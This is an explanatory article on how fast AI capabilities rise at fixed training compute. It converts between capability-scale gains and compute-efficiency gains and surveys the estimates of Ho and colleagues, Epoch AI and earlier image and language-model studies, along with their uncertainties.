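# How fast AI capabilities rise at fixed training compute

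## What a capability gain at fixed training compute means

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and they have raised that number almost every year. More computation makes models more capable, but so do the better designs, training methods and data that researchers find. A new model will therefore often beat one from the year before that used just as much computation. The *fixed-compute gain* is the size of that yearly improvement when training computation stays the same. It matters for estimating how fast AI would keep improving if the supply of chips stopped growing or governments capped the size of training runs.

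Most research measures the same progress as a *compute efficiency gain*, which is how much less compute developers need each year to reach a capability that somebody has already reached, for example "six times less per year". The improvements that produce both kinds of gain are usually called *algorithmic progress*. The term covers every improvement that does not come from more training compute, including cleaner data and the extra training that developers do after the main run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, often says "software progress" instead, because better data may account for more of the gain than better algorithms do.

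### Counting the compute

*Training compute* is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP, essentially additions and multiplications) in a model's final training run. It differs from FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed.

Developers often don't publish how much compute they used to train a model, so outsiders estimate it. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) describes two methods. The first counts operations. A model processes each training example in a forward pass, and then a backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations, works out how to adjust the model. The total is therefore about three times the operations in a forward pass, multiplied by the number of examples and by the number of times the developer runs through the dataset. The second method multiplies training time by the number of chips, their peak speed, and the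 fraction of that speed the developer achieved. Erdil and Besiroglu often had to assume 30% for that fraction, so some published compute figures are rough.

### Putting capability on one scale

Capability is harder to measure. Researchers usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems on which a model gets a percentage score, but equal gains in percentage points don't always represent equal gains in capability. Hernandez and Brown (2020) point out in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is a much greater achievement than going from 89% to 94%, though both are gains of five points. Any single benchmark also separates models only during the short period when their scores fall in the middle, because weak models all score near zero on a hard benchmark and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one.

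Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by joining many benchmarks together. They assume that each model has one capability number C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a benchmark with slope 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73% and a model two units above it 88%. With a steeper slope, scores rise by the same amount over a narrower range of capability. Epoch AI compares this to chess, where players and puzzles can have Elo ratings on the same scale, and a player's rating predicts which puzzles they will solve.

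Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, choosing the values of C, D and α that best reproduced the scores. Two models can be compared even if they were scored on different benchmarks, as long as enough other models link those benchmarks. The fit uses no information about release dates or training compute, so any relation between capability and compute comes from the data rather than the scoring method.

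The equation alone does not set the scale. The predicted scores stay the same if you add a constant to every C and D, or if you multiply every C and D by a positive number and divide the slopes by it. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a commonsense language benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 (OpenAI's model of March 2023) scores 1.60, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 scores 1.81, and GPT-5 at its "high" reasoning setting scores 2.65. One *capability unit* is therefore about the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

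A single number leaves out differences in what a model does well. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall score predicted, and worse on a benchmark that involves images. But across benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted numbers account for about 81% of the variation on average, which is enough to estimate a trend.

### One improvement, two readings

With both axes in place, Ho and colleagues relate them by a straight line:

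C = k ln F + b.

F is training compute in FLOP and ln is the natural logarithm, so multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same amount of capability. The *scaling slope* k determines how much. Their central value for k is 0.168, an average over families of models that share a training recipe. At that slope, doubling compute adds about 0.12 units and multiplying it by ten adds about 0.39. The remaining term, b, is *algorithmic quality*, the part of a model's capability that its training compute does not explain.

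Suppose researchers find a better recipe that raises b by Δb and leaves k unchanged. On a graph of capability against log compute, the whole line shifts, and there are two ways to measure the shift.

When the line shifts up by Δb, a developer who keeps F the same gets a model that is Δb more capable. This increase is the fixed-compute gain.

A developer who only wants the old capability can get it with a smaller run. Writing F₁ and b₁ for the old recipe and F₂ and b₂ for the new one, equal capability means

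k ln F₁ + b₁ = k ln F₂ + b₂.

Collecting the compute terms on one side gives ln(F₁/F₂) = (b₂ − b₁)/k, and so

F₁/F₂ = exp(Δb/k).

The line has shifted left, and exp(Δb/k) is the compute efficiency gain. Ho and colleagues find that b rises by 0.297 a year among models that set capability records. With k = 0.168, the yearly efficiency gain is exp(0.297/0.168), or about 5.9. A rise of roughly 0.3 capability units a year at the same training compute is therefore equivalent to a roughly sixfold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. Some researchers use the term "effective compute" for actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. On these numbers, a year of algorithmic progress raises effective compute about sixfold at fixed training compute.

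Solving the conversion for the capability gain gives Δb = k ln(efficiency gain). An efficiency gain of 3× a year corresponds to a capability gain of about 0.18 units a year at fixed compute, and a gain of 10× to about 0.39. Because the relationship is logarithmic, people who disagree about whether efficiency rises 3× or 10× a year differ by only about a factor of two on how much models improve at fixed compute.

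Converting a capability gain into a compute saving magnifies small errors in k, because k is in the denominator of an exponent. The same upward shift of 0.297 would mean a saving of about 4.4× if k were 0.20, and about 12× if k were 0.12. The estimate of the capability gain also depends on k, though less heavily, because an analyst needs k to subtract the effect of compute growth before measuring the change in b. If two models used exactly the same training compute, k isn't needed, and the gain is the difference in their scores.

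Capability units are easier for most readers to understand when converted to points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a version of the scale that Epoch AI continuously updates. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the ECI uses the same S-curve with a different fitting technique, and it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On the original scale, those two models are 2.65 − 1.81 = 0.84 units apart, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points, and a gain of 0.3 units equals about 7.

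This conversion is approximate, because *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* specifies GPT-5 (medium) as the anchor, whereas the score of 2.65 belongs to GPT-5 at its high setting, and because scores shift slightly as new benchmark results come in. The same conversion puts GPT-4 at about 125, close to the 126.2 that Epoch AI lists in a September 2026 table, with an uncertainty range of 121 to 130.

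A 7-point gain translates only loosely into practical terms. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, when the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a stated success rate. By that rule, a 7-point gain multiplies the time horizon by between two and three.

### Where the two readings come apart

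The conversion holds only if the old and new lines are parallel. Some improvements change the slope k, and then both the saving and the gain depend on the size of the training run. "Algorithmic progress between 2020 and 2024" also becomes ambiguous, as Anson Ho, lead author of the benchmark-stitching paper, explains in an earlier essay, *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*. It could mean how much more compute the 2020 methods would need to match the 2024 results, or how much less the 2024 methods would need to match the 2020 results. These two factors are equal if the lines are parallel but can differ otherwise, and Ho notes that there was little reliable experimental evidence on how much they differ.

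*Distillation*, training a model on the outputs of another, usually larger model, breaks the equivalence in a different way. It shifts the line left by letting a developer reproduce an existing capability with a much smaller run. But Epoch AI explains that if the largest run so far used 10^25 FLOP, using distillation in another 10^25 FLOP run does not produce a better model, because there is no stronger teacher to learn from. If much of a measured efficiency gain came from distillation, it would therefore overstate how much frontier capabilities rose at fixed training compute over the same years.

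### How the measure developed

Early studies of algorithmic progress in neural networks held performance fixed and measured how the compute needed to reach it fell over time. This made sense when nobody had a good scale for capability, because compute, unlike accuracy, can be measured in a natural unit (FLOP).

Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, calculated how much compute later designs needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the correct label was among AlexNet's five best guesses 79.1% of the time. AlexNet took 90 passes through the 1.28 million training images to reach that score. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, took 4 passes and needed about half as many operations per image. It therefore used 44 times less compute, which means the compute needed had halved every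 16 months. Moore's law, the long-running trend in hardware efficiency, would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

The factor of 44 is sensitive to when AlexNet's training stopped. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and Hernandez and Brown calculate that stopping there would have reduced the factor to 30. They also worried that the rate might depend on the performance level they chose, so they repeated the measurement at the higher level reached by ResNet-50, a 2015 network. They found a halving time of 17 months, which reassured them.

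Erdil and Besiroglu found that the estimated rate of progress depends heavily on the accuracy threshold. At 60% accuracy (by the stricter measure that allows one guess), they estimated that compute requirements halved every 7.7 months. At 84% the halving time was 5.4 months. At 88%, close to the best models of the time, it was 0.67 months, which would mean a saving of about 250,000-fold every year. That last figure is not a reliable rate of progress, because older methods approach a ceiling and might need almost any amount of compute to reach a modern score. When the target is easy, early models can reach it by scaling up alone, so algorithms appear to contribute little. Most of the tenfold spread comes from the 88% threshold, but that is the range that matters to developers of frontier models.

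Erdil and Besiroglu avoided choosing a threshold by fitting one equation to all the models at once. A model's effective compute rises by a fixed amount for each unit of log compute and by another fixed amount for each passing year. The ratio of the yearly coefficient to the compute coefficient plays the same role as Δb/k above, and it gives a single efficiency gain that applies at every performance level. They found that compute requirements halved about every nine months, an efficiency gain of 2.5× a year. The 95% confidence interval was 4 to 25 months, or 8× down to 1.4× a year. This method requires an assumption about the shape of the curve, and they had too little data to estimate the gain precisely.

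Fixing performance has a deeper limitation, which Hernandez and Brown recognized. A study of this kind can only start once somebody has reached the target, so it misses the progress that made the target reachable. They suspected that this missing progress was the larger part. They guessed that scaling up the game-playing methods of 2013 to match AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go a few years later, could have taken a thousand or more times as much compute. The upward reading avoids this problem because it doesn't require estimating how much compute an old method would need to reach a new result.

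One early experiment measured the capability gain at fixed compute. Erdil and Besiroglu describe how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network for recognising handwritten digits and added modern techniques one at a time. He cut its error rate by more than half without additional compute or data. But when he replaced the network with a small modern Transformer at the same compute, it performed poorly. Because a method that works best at today's compute budgets can do worse than older methods at a 1989 budget, any report of a fixed-compute gain needs to state the budget.

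Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) named the two readings in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The *access effect* is the leftward shift, in which more actors can afford to reach a given level of performance over time. The *performance effect* is the upward shift, in which an actor with a given budget can reach a higher level than before. They took the pair from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020), which drew the same distinction for the amount of training data instead of compute.

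Pilz and colleagues were interested in who gains which capabilities, and when. If every developer benefits from an improvement, small developers reach last year's frontier while large ones move beyond it, so capabilities spread without the leaders losing their lead. They make an exception for tasks with a performance ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, which programs have done with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. On such a task, the access effect can continue for decades, with the same accuracy requiring less and less compute, long after the performance effect has shrunk to almost nothing.

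### What stays fixed and what does not

Pilz and colleagues put dollars rather than FLOP on their horizontal axis, so "fixed" means a constant budget. That budget buys more operations every year because chips deliver more computation per dollar. They cite a doubling of price performance about every two years for machine learning processors. At a scaling slope of 0.168, that alone would add about 0.06 capability units a year to what a constant budget can achieve (again simple arithmetic). The fixed-compute gain excludes this because it holds constant the number of operations in the final training run, regardless of their cost or the chips used.

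Fixing F, the compute used in the final training run, holds nothing else constant. Developers first carry out many trial runs to find out which methods work, and F excludes this *experiment compute*. For example, EfficientNet's structure came partly from an automated search over many candidate networks, but the 44-fold saving counts only the training of the chosen network. Hernandez and Brown list this omission among the main limitations of their study.

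Training compute figures also leave out the compute used to make training data. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97% of the capability of the larger model BERT with 3% of BERT's training compute. This was possible only because DistilBERT learned from BERT, whose own training is not included in the 3%. The compute used to generate synthetic data, which is text that one model writes for another to learn from, is also left out. Ho and colleagues removed distilled models like DistilBERT from their main analysis for this reason, but they could not do the same for synthetic data because developers rarely say how much of it they used.

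Inference compute, the computation a model uses when it answers, also affects scores. Since late 2024, many leading models have worked through problems at length before replying, and they score higher when allowed to work longer. GPT-5's 2.65 is for its high setting, and Ho and colleagues kept a model's best score when it had several on the same benchmark under different settings. Part of a measured gain at fixed training compute may therefore come from using more inference compute.

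The historical gain of 0.3 units a year may not hold during a slowdown, because it comes from a period when developers were also buying more chips for experiments, data generation and running their models. They could keep doing so under a legal cap on the size of a single training run, but not if chip production halted.

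## Estimates from statistical models of released systems

The estimate of 0.3 capability units a year comes from a statistical analysis of released models. Newer models usually have both more training compute and better algorithms and data, so a graph of capability over time combines the effects of both. To separate them, the analyst needs to know how much capability the extra compute would have added by itself.

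### Estimating the effect of compute first

Ho and colleagues first estimate the scaling slope k, which is the slope of capability against log training compute when algorithmic quality is fixed. They look for families of models that a developer trained with the same algorithms and data but different amounts of compute, so that differences in capability within a family should come from compute. They had enough data for three families of four models each, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. The average slope is 0.168.

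Once they have k, they can calculate b for every model. Among models that were at the frontier of capability on release, excluding distilled ones, they find that b rises with release date by 0.297 units a year.

The result depends on which family supplies k:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Fixed-compute gain, units a year (95% interval) | Compute efficiency gain a year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
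| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.48) | 5× (2× to 10×) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 (0.05 to 0.47) | 4× (1× to 10×) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.49) | 20× (7× to 50×) |

Every row covers frontier models from all developers, not just Meta, and the rows differ only in the assumed value of k. The intervals are too narrow because they account for the scatter of b around its trend but not for uncertainty in k. Taking the three families together, Ho and colleagues put the fixed-compute gain at roughly 0.1 to 0.5 units a year and the efficiency gain at 1× to 50×.

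LLaMA 3.1 accounts for most of the upper end. Its slope is low because the larger models in the family outperform the smaller ones by less than their extra compute would suggest. Distillation could explain this, but as far as Ho and colleagues know, Meta did not distil the small LLaMA 3.1 models. They distrust the estimate but have no strong reason to exclude it.

The method also assumes that a slope measured on Meta's models applies to other companies' models. Even with the right k, b is a noisy measure. xAI's Grok 4 scored 2.51 on the capability scale. GPT-5, released about a month later, scored 2.65 with around a fifth of the training compute. At k = 0.168, GPT-5's algorithmic quality works out to about 0.41 units higher, which is more than a typical year's progress in one month. Most of that gap probably reflects differences between the two companies or errors in the compute estimates.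 When only a few models set records, such differences can easily show up in a trend line as progress over time.

### Other ways to fit the same data

Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis with different choices.

They first put the distilled models back in. Outsiders often can't tell which models are distilled, and even a record-setting model such as OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from a larger one. Including them adds a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to the estimate of k, which falls slightly to 0.1625. The fixed-compute gain stays at about 0.3, but its interval widens to 0.0–0.5.

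Another variant follows the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable models, so a small model can count as an advance if it is unusually good for its compute. This raises the estimated efficiency gain to about 9× a year, which corresponds to a fixed-compute gain of 0.37. This estimate may be more relevant under a cap on training compute, since a developer who could not scale up would want the best recipe available, whoever had found it. But choosing the highest values of b also favours models with underestimated compute.

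The families contain only a dozen models in total, so Ho and colleagues also estimated k from every model with a compute figure. This gives a slope of 0.22 and a fixed-compute gain of 0.21 among capability leaders, or 0.27 among the models with the highest b. Ho and colleagues point out that the larger sample introduces a bias. Models with more compute also tend to be newer and have better algorithms, so the slope includes some of the algorithms' contribution, which makes k too high and the fixed-compute gain too low.

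The last variant uses an ordinary least squares regression to estimate the effects of compute and release date at the same time, and gives a fixed-compute gain of 0.37. Because compute and release date rise together, the data provide little information for separating their effects, and a small change in the data could change how much of the gain is attributed to each.

| Method | k | Fixed-compute gain, units a year (95% interval) | Compute efficiency gain a year (95% interval) |
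|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 0.168 | 0.30 | 6× |
| Distilled models included | 0.163 | 0.30 (0.0 to 0.5) | 5× |
| Models with the highest b | 0.168 | 0.37 (arithmetic) | 9× |
| k from all models, capability leaders | 0.22 | 0.21 (0.02 to 0.41) | 2.7× (1.1× to 6.5×) |
| k from all models, highest b | 0.22 | 0.27 (0.20 to 0.34) | 3.5× (2.6× to 4.8×) |
| Ordinary least squares | 0.12 (arithmetic) | 0.37 (0.29 to 0.46) | 20× (7× to 40×) |

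The central estimates of the fixed-compute gain all lie between about 0.2 and 0.4, and the highest is less than twice the lowest. The efficiency gains vary more, from 2.7× to 20×, a sevenfold range. Direct comparisons of models with similar training compute, which don't depend on k, give a median of about 0.4.

### Splitting frontier progress between compute and everything else

Ho and colleagues find that record-setting models gained a total of 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The figure does not depend much on the choice of benchmarks. When they dropped random subsets of benchmarks and refitted the scale 100 times, the median was 0.54.

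If 0.297 of the 0.55 units came from better algorithms and data, the remaining 0.253 came from more compute. Dividing by k gives 0.253/0.168 = 1.51, and exp(1.51) is about 4.5, so the split implies that the training compute of frontier models grew about 4.5× a year. This calculation uses published figures and assumes that the same k applies to every frontier model. Epoch AI tracks training compute separately and estimates that it has grown about 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×.

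The agreement confirms that the compute figures in the sample are reasonable, but it doesn't show which value of k is right. Ho and colleagues calculated b by subtracting k ln F from capability, so undoing the subtraction should roughly return the compute growth of the models in their sample, whatever value of k they used. Repeating the check with the LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 rows gives compute growth of 4.3× and 3.5×. Neither is far from the independent figure, though the two values of k imply efficiency gains of 4× and 20×.

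On the central numbers, improvements other than compute account for 0.297/0.55, or 54%, of frontier progress. The forecaster Eli Lifland, in a post on software and hardware progress, reached 55% by combining several estimates of the efficiency gain, for which his best guess was 6.3× a year. He reports that Anson Ho's informal estimate was about 50%. If E is the yearly efficiency gain and G is the yearly growth in training compute, the share is

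ln E / (ln E + ln G).

With E = 6.3 and G = 4.5, this gives 55%.

The spread now has a simple explanation. Write S for total frontier progress, 0.55 units a year. The fixed-compute gain is what remains after subtracting the effect of compute growth:

Δb = S − k ln G.

Dividing by k gives the logarithm of the efficiency gain:

ln E = S/k − ln G.

The efficiency gain is much more sensitive to k than the fixed-compute gain is, because here k divides the whole of S. With S at 0.55 and G at 4.5, a slope k of 0.12 gives a fixed-compute gain of 0.37 and an efficiency gain of about 22×. Raising k to 0.22 lowers the fixed-compute gain to 0.22 and the efficiency gain to 2.7×. These are almost exactly the results of the least squares regression and of the variant that estimates k from all models, respectively. The large gap between their figures for algorithmic progress therefore comes mainly from different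 estimates of how much a larger training run helps.

### Whether the gain rose in 2024

The main estimate is an average over models released since 2023, and progress may have sped up during that time. Ho and colleagues tested for this by fitting two connected straight lines to the frontier. The fit was best when the lines met at April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 units a year after it, or 1.95 times as fast.

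Ho and colleagues did not publish separate fixed-compute gains for the two periods, but the subtraction above gives rough estimates. If k was 0.168 and training compute grew 4.5× a year in both periods, compute contributed 0.253 units a year in each, and the fixed-compute gain rose from 0.10 to 0.44 units a year. The table shows how these estimates change under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Gain before April 2024 | Gain after April 2024 |
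|---|---|---|
| k = 0.168, compute grows 4.5× a year | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| k = 0.12, compute grows 4.5× a year | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| k = 0.22, compute grows 4.5× a year | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| k = 0.168, compute growth slows from 4.5× to 2× a year | 0.10 | 0.57 |

The increase is 0.34 in each of the first three rows because the same amount is subtracted from both periods' figures. The ratio between the periods is much less informative because it ranges from 3 to 17, depending on how close the early figure is to zero.

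Faster compute growth is unlikely to explain the acceleration. For the fixed-compute gain to have stayed at 0.10, training compute would have had to grow about 33× a year after April 2024. But according to an article on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Ho wrote in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If so, the estimate subtracts too much for compute growth in the recent period, and the true fixed-compute gain is higher than 0.44.

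It is unclear whether the break is real. Ho and colleagues had set 2× as the threshold for detecting an acceleration, and this one fell just short. When they ran the same procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, it gave a false positive 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% of the time under some conditions. They recommend the procedure for flagging possible accelerations that need other evidence. When they extended the data back to 2019, the overall rate fell to 0.42 units a year, and they again found an acceleration in mid-2024, this time of 1.7×. But the earlier scores are sparse and unreliable.

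A later Epoch AI analysis found that growth in the ECI accelerated by 90%, also in April 2024. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the ECI rose about 8 points a year before then and 15 after. Subtracting 6 points a year for compute leaves 2 points before and 9 after. The ECI uses the same method and many of the same benchmark scores, so this result is not independent confirmation. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures time horizons on a separate set of tasks. Epoch AI found that growth in these time horizons accelerated by less, 40%, in October 2024.

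The timing suggests that the faster rise came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November 2026, the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. About 8 of the 14 points are gains at fixed training compute if training compute kept growing at 4.5× a year, and all 14 are if it did not grow. Some of these gains come from extra inference compute.

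At k = 0.168, compute growth of 4.5× a year would by itself produce about 6 points, which leaves none of the non-reasoning models' gain to attribute to better algorithms and data. It is hard to believe that these models had no algorithmic progress. Either their training compute grew more slowly than 4.5× a year, or the slope taken from the LLaMA families is too high. If the slope is too high, all the fixed-compute gains calculated with it are too low.

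The fixed-compute gain probably rose in 2024, though by an uncertain amount, so an average of 0.3 may understate the recent pace.

### The earlier estimate from text prediction

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) covers models from 2012 to 2023 and estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Many later papers quote this as 3× a year. It was the standard estimate for language models before Ho and colleagues put benchmarks on a common scale.

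They measured performance by a model's *loss*, which is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the words that actually come next. They used three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank, because researchers had reported results on them for many years. They had enough information to use about 231 of more than 400 models.

Their starting point was a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss L from its number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers inside it) and the amount of training data D:

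L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here E is the loss that no model can avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants. Larger models and larger datasets reduce the loss, with diminishing returns. To include algorithmic progress, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" parameters and "effective" data, which grow exponentially with the calendar year. In their model, a 2022 system performs like an older one with more parameters and more data. Training compute is approximately 6ND, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data.

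They tried about 90 versions of this equation and tested how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, compute requirements halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7× per year, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.4×. Pooling the ten best versions gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

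The preferred version assumes that algorithmic progress gives the same proportional saving at every scale. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also tested versions in which the exponents α and β change over time, so that newer methods benefit more from scale. These predicted the models left out of the fit almost as well, so the data could not show whether improvements help equally at every scale or help more in large training runs.

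Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute more of the improvement to compute than the later study does. Between 2014 and 2023, algorithmic progress had the same effect as increasing compute about 22,000-fold, while actual training compute grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for a little under two-thirds of the total. The researchers also used Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution to performance over every order in which the factors could have been added. This method attributes 60% to 95% of the improvement to compute and 5% to 40% to algorithms. The 22,000-fold figure comes only from extending the yearly rate, and the researchers caution that no pair of models in their data shows even a 10,000-fold reduction in required compute.

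It makes sense that algorithms have a larger share in the 2025 analysis, because the 2024 study deliberately leaves out post-training, which changes how well a model solves problems much more than how well it predicts Wikipedia. The 2024 study also ends before the first reasoning models. Lifland understands post-training to be the main reason Ho's informal share of 50% is higher than the published one. Neither study can separate better algorithms from better data, since both kinds of improvement reduce the training needed.

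The 2024 estimate has become less certain since publication. Its equation gives all developers the same algorithmic quality on any given date, which is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result substantially in either direction, and that progress might be up to nine times slower. He also found an error in the code, but correcting it changed the result little. A recalculation with updated data left the central estimate at 3× a year but widened the interval to between 1.5× and 64×.

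### How far the estimates disagree

In February 2026, Anson Ho surveyed the published estimates for Epoch AI's newsletter. For only or mainly pre-training, he lists 3× a year from the 2024 study, 3× from a forecasting paper by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and 6× from the two-step method, along with variants of that method. He also lists a median of 16× from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The 60× in the title comes from weighting the same data differently. Together, the intervals around these estimates run from about 1.1× to 300×.

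Ho thinks the main cause is a shortage of good data. Each model needs a release date, a compute estimate and a score on a measure that stays useful for years, and few models have all three. Most of the studies include some benefits of post-training, but developers publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to estimate its trend properly. Benchmark scores can also rise faster than usefulness if developers optimise for the tests, and Ho expects this has inflated the estimates slightly.

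Ho still thinks progress of several times a year is likely, because different estimation methods agree on at least that much. His own guess, counting post-training, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He does not hold it firmly. He points out that DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at 10× a year its training methods would be about a million times more efficient, but the two models' designs don't look different enough to explain that. He suspects that better data, and improvements that help more at larger scales, make up much of the difference, but he isn't convinced that they are enough.

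Epoch AI does not appear to have published an overall estimate since Ho's survey. Its page on software progress, which includes work up to September 2026, lists none, and its *Trends in AI* dashboard gives growth rates for compute and chips but not for software. Other publications use different numbers from the same literature. Epoch AI's review of its 2025 work describes models becoming 3× cheaper to develop each year, while *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites 6×. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3× to 60×. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds a model of automated AI research and finds that existing estimates disagree more about the rate of efficiency progress than about any other input to the model.

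The disagreement about the fixed-compute gain is much smaller. At k = 0.168, Ho's guess of 10× corresponds to 0.39 units a year, but adding 0.25 for compute growth would bring total progress to 0.64, more than the 0.55 that Ho and colleagues observed. Somebody who believes in an efficiency gain of 10× should therefore also believe in a smaller k, a faster frontier trend or slower compute growth. If the trend and the compute growth are right, the formula for the share of progress gives the gain without needing k. The following figures are arithmetic, with total progress of 0.55 units and compute growth of 4.5× a year:

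| Compute efficiency gain a year | Share of frontier progress | Fixed-compute gain, units a year | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 32% | 0.17 | 4 |
| 3× | 42% | 0.23 | 6 |
| 6× | 54% | 0.30 | 7 |
| 10× | 60% | 0.33 | 8 |
| 50× | 72% | 0.40 | 9 |

Ho's 80% interval for efficiency gains spans a factor of 25, up to 60× a year, but the corresponding fixed-compute gain ranges only from 0.17 to 0.40. The calculation assumes that each efficiency estimate applies to frontier models, but MIRI's estimate measures how quickly later developers reproduce a capability with less compute. Distillation can speed that up without improving the best models.

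## Comparing released models trained with equal compute

Most of the estimates above depend on the scaling slope k, which is uncertain. Comparing models trained with about the same compute avoids this problem, because there is almost no effect of extra compute to subtract.

Ho and colleagues try this in an appendix. They pick a level of training compute and start from a model near that level that was at the capability frontier when released. They then collect later models whose training compute was within a factor of √2 of the chosen level. Within this group, or bucket, they keep only the models that beat everything before them. If at least three points remain, they fit a straight line to capability over time and use its slope to estimate the fixed-compute gain.

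This produced 19 usable buckets, the largest centred on about 4,000 times as much compute as the smallest:

| Bucket centres (FLOP) | Buckets | Models per bucket | Fixed-compute gain, units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23.05 to 10^23.25 | 3 | 6 to 7 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| 10^23.55 to 10^24.05 | 5 | 4 to 7 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| 10^24.45 to 10^24.95 | 6 | 6 to 10 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| 10^25.25 to 10^25.45 | 3 | 5 to 9 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
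| 10^26.55 to 10^26.65 | 2 | 3 | 1.2 |

The median gain is 0.4 units (about 10 ECI points) a year, somewhat above the 0.30 from the two-step fit. The gains don't rise or fall steadily with compute, and Ho and colleagues say they have too little data to tell whether larger training runs benefit more.

The 19 buckets provide less evidence than their number suggests because many of them overlap. Each covers a twofold range of compute, but many neighbouring centres are only a factor of 1.26 apart, so those buckets share about two-thirds of their range. No more than about seven of the 19 are separate from one another, and the median of the separate buckets is also about 0.4.

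The two highest buckets provide especially weak evidence because they contain only three models each, so a single unusual model could change the slope a great deal. The lines in these buckets also probably cover less than a year, since xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, is the only model above 2 × 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's 2025 list of the largest training runs.

Errors in the compute figures are a more general problem. Many companies don't publish enough for anyone to count the operations used in training, so Epoch AI sometimes infers training compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that would explain the new model's scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model in the wrong compute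 bucket.

Inferring compute from a model's scores can also hide the gain that researchers want to measure. If a model scores well because of a better training recipe, this method attributes some of the improvement to extra compute and moves the model to a higher compute bucket. For this reason, Epoch AI declined to infer a figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro.

### Working through individual pairs

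Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates their training compute at 3.6 × 10^25 and 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a difference of about 6%. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, they score 1.81 and 2.22. Capability therefore rose by 0.41 units in eight months, which is

0.41 × 12/8 ≈ 0.6 units a year,

or about 15 ECI points a year.

The two compute figures are close, but both are uncertain. Epoch AI inferred the first from benchmark scores. It based the second on comments from Anthropic that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which could mean from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. If the model used the most compute in that range, the extra compute would explain 0.17 of the 0.41 units (using k = 0.168), and the fixed-compute gain would fall to about 0.36 units a year. If it used the least, the gain would rise to about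 0.9 units a year.

The score of 2.22 also comes from a setting that let Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason at length before answering, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not do. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, also without this setting, scored 1.97. So capability rose by 0.16 units in four months without extended reasoning, or about 0.5 units a year if the update used little additional compute. Some of the remaining 0.25-unit gain came from extra inference compute.

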